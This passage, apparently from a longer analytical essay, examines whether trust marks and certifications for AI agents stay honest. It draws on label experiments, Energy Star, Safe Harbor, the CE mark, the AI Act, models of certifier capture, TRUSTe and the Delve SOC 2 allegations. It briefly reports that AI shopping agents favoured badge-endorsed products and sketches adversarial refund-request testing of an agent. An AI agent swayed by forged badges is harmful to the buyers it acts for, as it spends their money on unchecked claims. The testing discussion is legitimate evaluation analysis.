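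Study 3 also found that participants who saw a labeled system alongside an unlabeled one rated the unlabeled one about 0.3 points lower, on both competence and intention to use, than participants who saw no labels. As a mark spreads, part of its value may therefore come from avoiding this penalty, which also falls on good agents whose makers haven't applied.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, measured a decision about money, though the money was imaginary. They asked 520 people in Germany how much of a €100,000 inheritance they would hand to an investment adviser. For one group the adviser was human. The others had an AI called FinBot and received one of three descriptions of it:

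- With no information about its quality, participants invested €51,673 on average.
- With a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars, they invested €54,454.
- With formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly for every possible input, they invested €56,020.

Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 without any information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Differences this small could easily be chance. Participants felt they understood FinBot better after reading about the proof, but they didn't trust it more. News that the investment had made or lost money affected their trust much more than the type of assurance did.

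In a preregistered online study, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) also found that trust seals for AI generally had no effect on trust. But trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal.

Different wording may explain why these results conflict. Participants in the robo-advisor study read that TÜV's certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, while those in *Beyond Black Boxes* read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, a certifier that is frank about the limits of its mark makes the mark much less valuable.

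### Strong evidence or any label

If readers respond to the presence of a label and not to the evidence behind it, a weak mark is worth as much as a strong one and costs less to get. The experiments mostly suggest that readers do respond this way. A mathematical proof is far stronger evidence than a certificate about procedures, but it raised the average investment in FinBot by only about €1,600. The median rose from €50,000 to €65,000, so a larger study might find a real effect. Listing seven principles on the label in *Beyond Black Boxes* raised trust, although the list added no evidence that the system followed them. Participants in the seal study by Wischnewski and colleagues wanted mathematical verification most, even though it was the option they understood least.

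Readers can tell a label's grades apart. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green label. Trust, intention to use and the price people would pay all rose from red to green, even though Pfeuffer deliberately didn't explain what a product had to do to earn each color. Participants rated products without a label about the same as yellow ones. In a voluntary scheme, a company expecting a red label would therefore do better to show none.

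Amtivo's *Britain's £5 Billion Trust Problem* reports that 31.9 percent of 1,560 British adults surveyed thought they recognized at least one of three trust marks that the researchers had made up. Amtivo sells certification, so it has an interest in publicizing such findings.

Experience can correct a misleading label, but only when users notice the system's errors. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of an experiment with 644 participants, reports that certification raised trust in an AI system from 3.19 to 3.53 before people used it. After they used it, trust depended mainly on how reliable the system was, and a system that worked badly disappointed people more if it was certified.

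### The padlock and the blue check

People often assume a mark covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues mention a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for the business and security practices of online shops. The study found that the seal also raised customers' expectations of the products.

The browser padlock is the best-known case. It meant that the connection to a website was encrypted, so nobody in between could read or alter the traffic, but many people took it to mean that the site was safe. This did limited harm while few criminals used encryption. Then the certificates needed for encryption became free, and browsers began to warn users about sites without them. Phishing sites imitate real sites to steal passwords, and by late 2018 the security company PhishLabs found the padlock on about half of them, up from a quarter a year earlier. In research Google published in 2021, only 11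 percent of participants correctly understood the icon. Google replaced it in Chrome in 2023 with a neutral settings icon, explaining that nearly all phishing sites now used encryption.

The phishing sites' padlocks were accurate because their connections were encrypted, so heavier penalties for false padlocks would have achieved nothing. The padlock failed as a sign of an honest site because dishonest sites could get it just as easily. A mark that truthfully confirms who operates an AI agent could fail in the same way if readers take it as a promise of good conduct.

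Twitter's blue check changed meaning because the company changed the rule for who could have one. From 2009 it marked accounts, mostly of public figures and organizations, whose identity Twitter had confirmed. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began giving the same check to people who paid $8 a month. Within days, a paid account posing as the drugmaker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free, and the real company had to apologize for the confusion. Twitter paused the scheme, relaunched it in December and removed the old checks the following April. Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans for *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) and found that more than half misunderstood Twitter's criteria for the check.

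On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of its three findings was that the blue check deceived users, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. The law forbids platforms to claim falsely that they have verified users, though it doesn't require them to verify anyone. The other two findings concerned advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the check. American officials condemned the fine, and X challenged it in the EU's General Court in February 2026. X had sold checks throughout the three years between the rule change and the fine.

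### Programs as readers

Programs check marks more thoroughly than people do. A browser checks a website's certificate at every new secure connection, including the site's name and the expiry date, which few people would do. A store's software could likewise check that an agent's credential is genuine, covers the right version and is still valid. This would stop companies from using a copied or expired badge.

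But a program applies whatever rule someone gave it. Browsers let phishing sites through because their rule concerned the connection, not the owner's honesty. If a store accepts any credential from a list of approved certifiers, the weakest certifier's credential gives the same access as the strongest's, so companies have an incentive to choose the cheapest. A stricter rule could require an outside test that covered payments and took place within the past three months. With rules like this, programs could reward strong evidence more consistently than people do. However, a mistake in the rule affects every transaction, and a company that learns the rule can do exactly the minimum it requires.

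An AI agent that shops by looking at web pages may read a badge more like a person does. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had AI agents choose products in a mock online store and found that the agents favored products carrying the store's endorsement. Any seller can put a picture of a badge on a page, so it is safer to have ordinary software verify the credential before the agent chooses.

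## Marks that companies award themselves

The fastest way for a company to get a mark is to award it to itself, which the EU's AI Act allows for most kinds of high-risk AI. A company that sells an agent for screening job applications, for example, can put it on sale without anyone outside the company examining it. The company follows a procedure called internal control, whose text appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical file with the act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the agent as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark, and keeps the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

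Under self-declaration there is no certifier to pay, so the fee F is zero. A dishonest company can pass its own check for little more than the cost of the paperwork, so C is close to zero too. The separating condition then shrinks to roughly

H < V < pL

A mark that companies award themselves stays honest only if it is worth more than the cost of complying and less than the expected penalty for lying. Its honesty therefore depends almost entirely on what happens after the company signs. Energy Star, the Safe Harbor privacy scheme and the CE mark on ordinary goods all have long records of that stage.

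### Energy Star

Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products. Before 2011, manufacturers of most products reported their own efficiency figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested this system with four invented companies and 20 invented products. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), all four companies became Energy Star partners. The program approved 15 of the products, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

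One of the approved products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. Nobody questioned a heat pump that was supposedly more efficient than any product on the program's website. Real businesses found two of the invented companies on the list of partners and contacted them, wanting to buy their products.

Energy Star asked for independent verification of only four of the 20 products. This worked in two cases, where the program had chosen the verifying firm. In a third case, GAO got around the requirement by simply certifying that the product met a safety standard for ozone emissions.

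The label had meanwhile become more valuable, so V was rising while C stayed near zero. Federal agencies had to buy efficient products, which in many categories meant those with the label, and the 2009 stimulus law provided nearly $300 million for rebates on Energy Star appliances.

GAO's test did not measure how many real products carried the label falsely. Its invented companies had no reputation or sales to lose, and GAO did not examine the checks made after products went on sale. Program officials relied on those checks, especially on manufacturers testing each other's products. Rivals did catch some problems, and their complaints led to a 2008 agreement between LG and the Department of Energy on how to test certain refrigerators. In another case, a department investigation led the manufacturer Haier to discover that a faulty part might have made four freezer models use more energy than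 it had reported. A company can evidently sign a false declaration in good faith, and it may not discover the error without an outside check. By 2007, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency, which helps run the program, had seen no evidence that self-certification was effective.

Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the program overhauled its procedures after the GAO report. Since 2011, it has required a recognized laboratory to test each product and an outside body to certify it. The certification bodies also retest a sample of certified models every year. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, presents Energy Star as an example for certifying AI. It is a reasonable example of outside certification, but not of self-declaration, under which the program approved the gasoline alarm clock.

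### Safe Harbor and its successors

From 2000 to 2015, American companies could join a scheme called Safe Harbor to receive personal data from the EU. Each year, a company certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles, and the department included the company on a public list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that broke their promise or falsely claimed to be members.

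Chris Connolly, a director of the consultancy Galexia, compared companies' websites with the scheme's membership list. In *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), he counted 206 organizations that falsely claimed to be members. He told a European Parliament committee that the count had risen to 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013 (*EU/US Safe Harbor*, 2013). By then, one in seven public claims of membership was false. The share had been much the same in 2008, when there were 1,109 current members, so false claims grew roughly in line with membership.

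These false claims were easy to detect, since anyone could look up a company on the list. Galexia gave its findings to the authorities, apparently with little effect. Many of the false claims seem to have come from former members that had let their certification lapse and left the claim on their websites. More than half of the false claims in 2008 were over a year old, and the oldest dated from 2003. Private seals didn't help much either. The seal company TRUSTe still certified 26 organizations as Safe Harbor members when they were no longer on the current list.

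Real members often fell short too. In 2008, only 348 of the 1,109 passed Connolly's basic test, which covered just one of the seven principles, on enforcement and resolving disputes. His test was sometimes strict, failing 107 members because their arbitrators charged too much for ordinary consumers and 151 because people had to use a password or contact the company to see its privacy policy. But even if all of these had passed, 45 percent of members would still have failed. The Department of Commerce had recently issued an official certification mark, and 13 of the 26 organizations displaying it passed. That is a better rate than for members in general but still too low for the mark to be much use, though 26 is a small sample.

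The FTC brought its first six cases over false membership claims in 2009. Connolly points out that it chose small companies, although household names were also making false claims, and imposed no real sanctions. With six cases among 206 false claimants, the chance of being caught was about 3 percent. If a case cost a company $100,000 in legal fees and embarrassment, the expected penalty was about $3,000, which is probably less than many companies would have to spend to protect personal data properly.

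Enforcement later picked up somewhat. The FTC brought 39 Safe Harbor cases in all, according to Benton's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges They Falsely Claimed Participation*. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 because of US surveillance, and Privacy Shield replaced it the following year. By December 2019 the FTC had brought 21 cases under Privacy Shield, and the law firm Willkie (2020) counted 27 a month later.

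The penalties remained light. A typical settlement prohibited the company from misrepresenting its participation again. The FTC also required one company, EmpiriStat, to keep protecting the data it had collected under the scheme, or to return or delete it. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking the resulting order. A company could therefore make a false claim until the FTC noticed and then stop, usually without a fine.

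Safe Harbor had defenders. Company executives interviewed by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said that the threat of FTC enforcement and of damage to their reputation strongly encouraged compliance (FPF, 2013). Executives have an obvious reason to say so, but one of Connolly's findings supports them. In 2013, nearly all the cloud service providers in the scheme complied with its main provisions on disputes and enforcement, and no major provider was on his list of false claimants. These companies typically also have direct contracts with their clients, and business clients can ask questions and take their money elsewhere. That pressure may have done more than the FTC to keep the providers honest.

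The court also struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, again over surveillance. Its successor, the Data Privacy Framework, still relies on companies certifying themselves and on the FTC catching those that lie. The US Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in Trump v. Slaughter has put the FTC's independence in question. The privacy group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for the framework. American and European officials disagree, Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

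### The CE mark on ordinary goods

The CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the EU rules that apply to it. Manufacturers assess many products themselves, including most electronics. For riskier products, they need an assessment from a notified body, an outside organization authorized by a national government. National market-surveillance authorities inspect some of the goods on sale.

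According to figures the European Commission published in 2017, 32 percent of the toys these authorities inspected broke EU rules on safety or consumer information, as did 40 percent of the personal protective equipment, 47 percent of the construction products and 58 percent of the electronics. The share among all goods on sale is probably lower, because inspectors look for products they already suspect. Some of the failures also concerned missing information rather than danger, but authorities that look for wrongly marked goods still find many of them.

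The figures don't show that outside assessment would solve the problem. Electronics did worst, but 40 percent of the protective equipment inspected also failed, even though a notified body has to examine most types of it. Inspectors may have chosen the two groups differently, so they can't be compared directly.

How far a self-awarded mark can be trusted depends heavily on the seller. Toy Industries of Europe, a trade group for established toymakers, reported in 2024 that it had bought more than 100 toys from third-party sellers on online marketplaces and that 80 percent failed EU safety standards. The group has an interest in making its members' competitors look bad, but the result is what one would expect from sellers that are far away, have no brand to protect and can reopen under another name. They have very little to lose, so L is close to zero even when somebody tests the toy.

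### High-risk AI under the AI Act

The AI Act extends the CE mark to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its *Article 43* (European Commission) sets out who assesses which systems. In July 2026, the European Union changed parts of that article and postponed the dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
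|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, access to essential services, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or courts | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric AI, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official European standards and chooses to; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 |

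The Omnibus makes clear that manufacturers can still assess some regulated products themselves when those products contain high-risk AI. The law on the product must allow self-assessment by manufacturers who follow official standards, and they must also follow standards covering all the AI requirements.

So the hiring agent's maker can assess its own product, however much the agent affects people's careers. The Commission may later require outside assessment for the systems in the first row, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. A customer-service agent that only handles refunds normally wouldn't be high-risk, so it wouldn't carry a CE mark under the act.

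Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. After the rules take effect, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The company that would have to redo the assessment is the first to decide whether a modification is substantial.

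On paper, the penalties are far heavier than any the FTC imposed under Safe Harbor. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With a €15 million fine, a false declaration worth €1 million a year stops being profitable once the yearly chance of a fine exceeds about 7 percent.

For small companies, however, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger firms. A startup with €10 million in turnover can therefore be fined at most €300,000. If it earns €1 million a year from an agent it could not lawfully sell, the fine alone won't deter it, even if it is sure to be caught within the year. Authorities can also order the product off the market, but as with revocation, the company keeps what it has already earned.

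### Self-assessment in STAR for AI

A company can get a self-declared mark for AI today through Level 1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI program. It fills in a questionnaire about its controls, based on the alliance's list of more than 200 control objectives for AI, and posts the answers in a public registry. At Level 2, an outside auditor certifies the company's management system under ISO/IEC 42001, but this doesn't mean that anyone has tested whether the agent can be talked into an improper refund.

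A customer can learn more from the questionnaire than from a badge. A bank can read what a vendor has written about its tool permissions, ask for evidence, and write the answers into a contract. The alliance also offers automated scoring, in which an AI model grades the answers. This may catch vague or incomplete answers, but a well-written false one could still score highly because the model doesn't inspect the vendor's systems.

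### When a company's own word is enough

Self-declaration has advantages. It costs little, which matters most to small companies, and it can keep up with software that changes every few weeks. It involves no certifier that could become careless or depend financially on the companies it certifies. The company also makes a specific promise in writing, under its own name. In the United States, a false promise can be a deceptive practice even if no law required the company to make it, and a customer who relied on it may be able to sue.

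American cars are probably the best example of self-declaration working. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves a model before it goes on sale. The federal road-safety agency buys and tests some new vehicles, and if a model fails, the manufacturer normally has to recall it and fix it for free. Nobody has tried both this system and outside approval in the same market, so it is hard to say how much of the success is due to self-declaration. But conditions are favorable because anyone with a test track can measure whether a car meets the standard, cars of the same model are much alike, and a carmaker with factories and dealers can't disappear after a recall.

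A self-declared mark can stay honest only if outsiders can measure breaches and a regulator looks for them and punishes them. Safe Harbor met the first condition, at least for claims of membership, and still failed. Connolly measured the false claims, but the regulator rarely acted and almost never imposed a serious penalty for one.

An AI agent's conduct is harder to measure than membership of a scheme, but it can sometimes be measured. Suppose a company declares that its agent pays at most one in 10,000 improper refund requests, but the true rate is ten in 10,000. An inspector who makes 3,000 improper requests has an 80 percent chance of getting at least two refunds. If the company's claim were true, the chance would be about 4 percent. An inspector could expose a serious lie with a few thousand conversations, which could be automated.

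The inspector must buy things before asking for refunds, and 3,000 purchases from the same store are expensive and conspicuous. The company could provide test accounts, but then it would know which conversations were tests. The result also depends on how persuasive the requests are. A company whose agent fails can argue that real customers are never that devious, and there is no agreed standard for the requests, as there is for the speed and barrier in a crash test. Unlike a car, the agent may also have changed by the time the inspector has finished.

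It is also unclear who would carry out inspections. In the EU, national authorities will be mainly responsible, and the Commission's AI Office will supervise some systems built on a company's own general-purpose models. But the Omnibus cites delays in setting up national supervision as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Many agents also work where an inspector can't simply start a conversation with them, such as inside a bank's payment system. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an authority can ask to see what the agent did. But unless the bank keeps its own records, the authority has to rely on logs held by the company whose declaration it is checking.

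## Certifiers paid by the companies they certify

An outside certifier can catch false claims that a company would never report about itself. In most schemes, though, the company chooses and pays its own certifier. Edelman notes in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that website certifiers earned a fee for each certificate they issued and nothing for a refusal. A strict certifier also loses renewals, and other applicants may hear about the refusal and go to a more lenient competitor. The people who rely on the mark would benefit from strictness, but they usually pay the certifier nothing.

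Certifiers reply that a mark known to be for sale would soon be worthless, so their own interest keeps them honest. Economists have worked out when this argument holds.

### Weighing a bribe against future fees

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Roland Strausz, 2005) models a certifier that bad applicants can bribe. Buyers discover a false certificate after relying on it and never trust the certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest as long as its future fees are worth more than one bribe.

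A simple version uses the symbols of the separating condition, in which V is the yearly value of the mark, F the fee, p the chance that someone catches a false bearer, and L what the bearer then loses. Suppose the test is too good to fool, so a company whose agent doesn't comply can get the mark only with a bribe. The most it would offer on top of the fee is V − F − pL, since a larger bribe would leave it worse off than having no mark. The certifier has n honest clients and spends k on inspecting each, so it makes n(F − k) a year. At an interest rate r, its future profits are worth n(F − k)/r, and taking the bribe puts them at risk with probability p. It stays honest if

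V − F − pL ≤ (p/r) × n(F − k)

In the earlier example, the fee is $50,000, the expected penalty pL is $200,000, and p and r are both 10 percent. If the certifier has 40 clients and spends $30,000 on each inspection, the right side is $800,000. The largest possible bribe is only $20,000 when the mark is worth $270,000 a year, so the certifier has no reason to take it. If the mark's value rises to $1.5 million a year, the bribe can reach $1.25 million, which is more than $800,000, and the certifier does better to accept.

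A rise in V raises the left side dollar for dollar. V doesn't appear on the right side, which grows only if the more valuable mark brings the certifier more clients or lets it charge more. A higher fee raises the right side a lot because every client pays it every year. In the example, raising the fee from $50,000 to about $61,000 is enough to make the certifier turn down the $1.25 million. But if competitors force the fee down to $31,000, the right side shrinks to $40,000, and the certifier gives in once the mark is worth more than $271,000. In his full model, Strausz similarly finds that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge, and favors one large certifier over several small ones.

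Making the test harder to fool can also increase the bribes companies are willing to pay certifiers. If a company can fool the test for $20,000, it won't pay a larger bribe than that. Once the test is hard to fool, the main risk is that the certifier is dishonest.

A certifier that meets the condition may still take bribes if it is offered several at once. With V at $1 million, a certifier with 40 clients turns down a single bribe of $750,000 because its expected loss from taking it is $800,000. Ten such bribes would bring in $7.5 million, but the certifier can lose its $8 million business only once. The chance that someone catches at least one of the ten false bearers is about 65 percent, so the expected loss is only $5.2 million.

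A company can bribe its certifier with a renewal, a consulting contract or a steady flow of referrals, so it rarely needs to make a secret payment.

### Truthful marks that reveal little

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) showed that a certifier can fail buyers without taking bribes or lying. Suppose the values of AI agents to buyers are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and the only certifier gives every applicant the same badge. Buyers pay $50,000, the average value, for an agent with the badge. They assume the worst about an agent without it and pay nothing. The certifier can therefore charge every company almost $50,000 and keep nearly all the money from sales, while buyers learn nothing about which agents are better.

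The certifier rejects agents that do more harm than good, because including them would lower what buyers pay for the rest. But it has no reason to grade the agents it accepts. Most AI marks also have a single grade, though this could be simply because a simple badge is easier to read.

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, while in Strausz's model competition makes honesty harder. Their results differ because Lizzeri's certifiers choose how much to reveal but can't lie. Competition may therefore make marks less vague, but it may also make certifiers more likely to accept bribes from applicants. A market for AI marks could easily have both vague marks and bribery.

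### Profit and reputation

Some certifiers also care about the public. In *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, Mahenc (2015) models a certifier that values both its own revenue and social welfare, and finds that it can certify honestly only if it gives welfare more weight. Consumers in the model can't tell green products from polluting ones, but they know that green products cost more to make, so they also judge products by price. The certifier influences that price through its fee. If it gives revenue more weight, it gains by letting polluting products carry the green label and sell at the same price as green ones.

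The certifier in Mahenc's model faces no threat of scandal, so the result shows what to expect when readers never learn the truth. In *Rating the Raters*, Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet (2009) studied a case in which readers eventually do learn it. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers usually pay for the grade. Investors in the model don't know whether an agency is honest on principle or only when honesty is profitable, so they judge it by how its past ratings turned out.

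If a rating agency earns enough from other business, concern for its reputation keeps it honest. But if most of its income comes from rating complex products, it inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. Investors then trust it, so its ratings sell well and a few lax ones attract little suspicion. Eventually some highly rated products default and investors stop trusting the agency. To recover, it has to be strict until they trust it again, and then the cycle can start over. If AI certifiers behave the same way, a mark's good record in its early years is fairly weak evidence of what it will be worth later.

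### Edelman's study of TRUSTe

Few studies have measured whether certified companies behave better, because doing so requires information that neither customers nor certifiers can see. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, got such information from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots tested websites. The robots entered a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. They also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, matched these results with the membership lists of two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, for roughly half a million of the most popular websites.

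| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe certified about 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones, so an untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely to carry its seal. Nearly 95 percent of the certified sites were still trustworthy, but a visitor who knew these figures would have treated the seal as a mild warning.

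The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. A more serious concern was that TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. When Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, the estimated effect was about half as large, but still unlikely to be due to chance.

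The seal also became less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy. The untrustworthy share was 1.8 percent in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006, with about 1,500 members at each date. Edelman lacked old test results, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. With that caveat, the trend fits his explanation that reputable founding members gave the seal a good reputation and worse sites later took advantage of it.

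Edelman also found little sign of enforcement. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe's terms also prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, did better, but the evidence is thin. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected if its members had been average, and a difference that small can easily be chance. Among the more complicated sites, Edelman's estimate for the BBBOnLine seal is negative, though not statistically significant. The results show no clear adverse selection, but they don't show that the seal worked.

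Both certifiers charged their members, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so the source of the money can't explain the difference between them. They more likely differed because BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. The stricter process was slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications. It reported only 631 certificates in all and later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

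### TRUSTe's reply and the 2014 case

TRUSTe responded to an early version of the study in September 2006. According to TRUSTe (2006), 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification, and every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. TRUSTe called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but said it was no authority on privacy and tended to err toward calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in the program and that a third had appeared on its member list by mistake.

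The objection to SiteAdvisor has some merit. TRUSTe's seal mainly covered what a site disclosed about personal data, and didn't restrict how much email it sent or what software it offered. Some of the 50 bad sites may have followed every TRUSTe rule. The seal would then have failed as the browser padlock did, by accurately certifying less than visitors assumed.

TRUSTe's own figures are less convincing. Rewriting a privacy policy is about as easy for a spammer as for an honest shop, so requiring everyone to do it doesn't separate them. The 12 percent refusal rate would help TRUSTe's case only if the refused applicants were mostly the bad ones, and TRUSTe didn't show that they were. Edelman replied that one of the departed sites, which sent a test address 485 emails a week, had held the certificate for at least 13 months.

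A later study, *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security* (Listokin, 2015), used different measures, a commercial trust score and records of data breaches, to compare certified and uncertified sites among the 10,000 most visited. Certified sites had better scores but also more breaches, and much of the difference reflected their size. Listokin then matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed between 2007 and 2015. She found no improvement from the TRUSTe seal and some sign of harm. But that result depended on which measure and which group of certified sites she used, and existing measures of website privacy barely agreed with one another.

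Listokin recounts that in 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe with skipping more than 1,000 yearly rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe had promised these checks, and its seal looked the same whether or not it had done them. The company settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each skipped check. The FTC also complained that TRUSTe had let clients keep calling it a nonprofit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe was therefore still a nonprofit in January 2006, when Edelman found so many bad sites among its members. Mahenc's model requires a certifier to put welfare ahead of revenue, and nonprofit status evidently doesn't ensure that.

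### The Delve affair

A much larger dispute about paid assurance began in March 2026 over SOC 2 reports, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. A Type II report assesses whether the safeguards worked over a period, often several months. SOC 2 is voluntary, but large companies commonly demand a report before they buy software, including AI products.

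Delve, a startup founded in 2023, helps companies prepare for these audits. It told Inc. in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers (*The Delve Scandal*, 2026). Investors had valued it at $300 million.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous employee of one of Delve's clients, accuses the company of faking compliance. The article draws on clients' experiences and on audit reports exposed through an unprotected spreadsheet. It alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, supplied evidence of board meetings that never happened, and sent more than 99 percent of its recent clients to two audit firms that approved whatever they received. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the analysis of the leak found nearly identical standard wording, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The analysis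 also found that all 259 Type II reports had the same conclusion, word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.

Audit firms often reuse wording, so the similarity doesn't prove that nobody tested the safeguards. If the files are genuine, though, it suggests that nobody adapted the conclusions to the client or even proofread them. The more serious allegation is that auditors reached conclusions before the observation period ended, when they couldn't yet have had the full evidence.

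Delve denies the allegations. It says that independent auditors issue the reports, that customers can choose their auditor, and that what the article calls fake evidence was standard templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders, in a video on April 3, called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". According to a summary of press coverage by the Mexican university UDLAP (2026), Delve dropped some audit firms from its network and offered clients free new audits, and its chief executive said that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

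Two plaintiffs are also suing Delve in a federal court in Texas, along with the AI recruiting company Mercor and the maker of LiteLLM, a widely used piece of AI software, according to ComplianceHub (2026). Attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM in March, and Mercor suffered a large data breach. LiteLLM had displayed security certifications obtained through Delve, and the amended complaint, filed on April 5, alleges that these rested on fabricated evidence. Even if that is true, the plaintiffs still have to connect the fabrication to the breach. The attackers used stolen credentials to publish their code, which an honest audit might not have prevented. LiteLLM's maker has since left Delve and said it would seek certification through another company.

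The accounting profession has responded without naming Delve. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, requires audit firms to have outside accountants review their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewing a single SOC 2 audit is often not enough. When reviewers see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timeline, they may now compare about five audits from different partners. If the firm used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, the work doesn't meet professional standards. The AICPA planned to start contacting reviewers of SOC 2 firms early in the review process from June 1. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* reports that the AICPA also promised to act against members involved with one compliance vendor if they turned out to have worked without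 a license, outside peer review or below professional standards. None of this establishes what Delve or its auditors did. In May, Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) noted that the allegations remained unproven.

The alleged arrangement would put an auditor under unusual pressure even if nobody offered a bribe. In Strausz's model, a certifier risks its future income by being lax, but an auditor that gets nearly all its clients from one platform can lose that income by being strict, because the platform can send those clients elsewhere.

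### Buyers who only collect certificates

The right side of the honesty condition assumes that a certifier loses all its business when someone exposes a false certificate. If only one client in ten leaves, the loss that restrains a certifier with 40 clients falls from $800,000 to $80,000. A client has little reason to leave as long as its own customers still accept the certificate.

Chio says that at many corporate buyers, the purchasing department demands a SOC 2 report, the vendor hands it over, and everyone moves on. He runs a company that assesses vendors' risks, so he has an interest in saying that reports aren't enough. DeepDelver's account of the vendor's side fits his description. DeepDelver's company wanted to get the job done quickly. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with another certification and a security test included. The company then had no time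 to rewrite policies it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them as they were. It was reassured partly by Delve's list of well-known clients, who may have been reassured in the same way.

Edelman suggests that worthless seals survive because some users are slow to learn that they are worthless and others never do. Corporate buyers may accept a report even when they know it is weak. An employee who has to show that every vendor has a SOC 2 report can do so just as well with a weak one, while questioning it delays the purchase and may upset colleagues who want the software. If a buyer finds that a certifier is careless, other buyers get most of the benefit.

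Buyers who treat all certificates alike also put strict certifiers at a disadvantage. A strict certifier has higher costs, takes longer and refuses more applicants, but its clients earn nothing extra.

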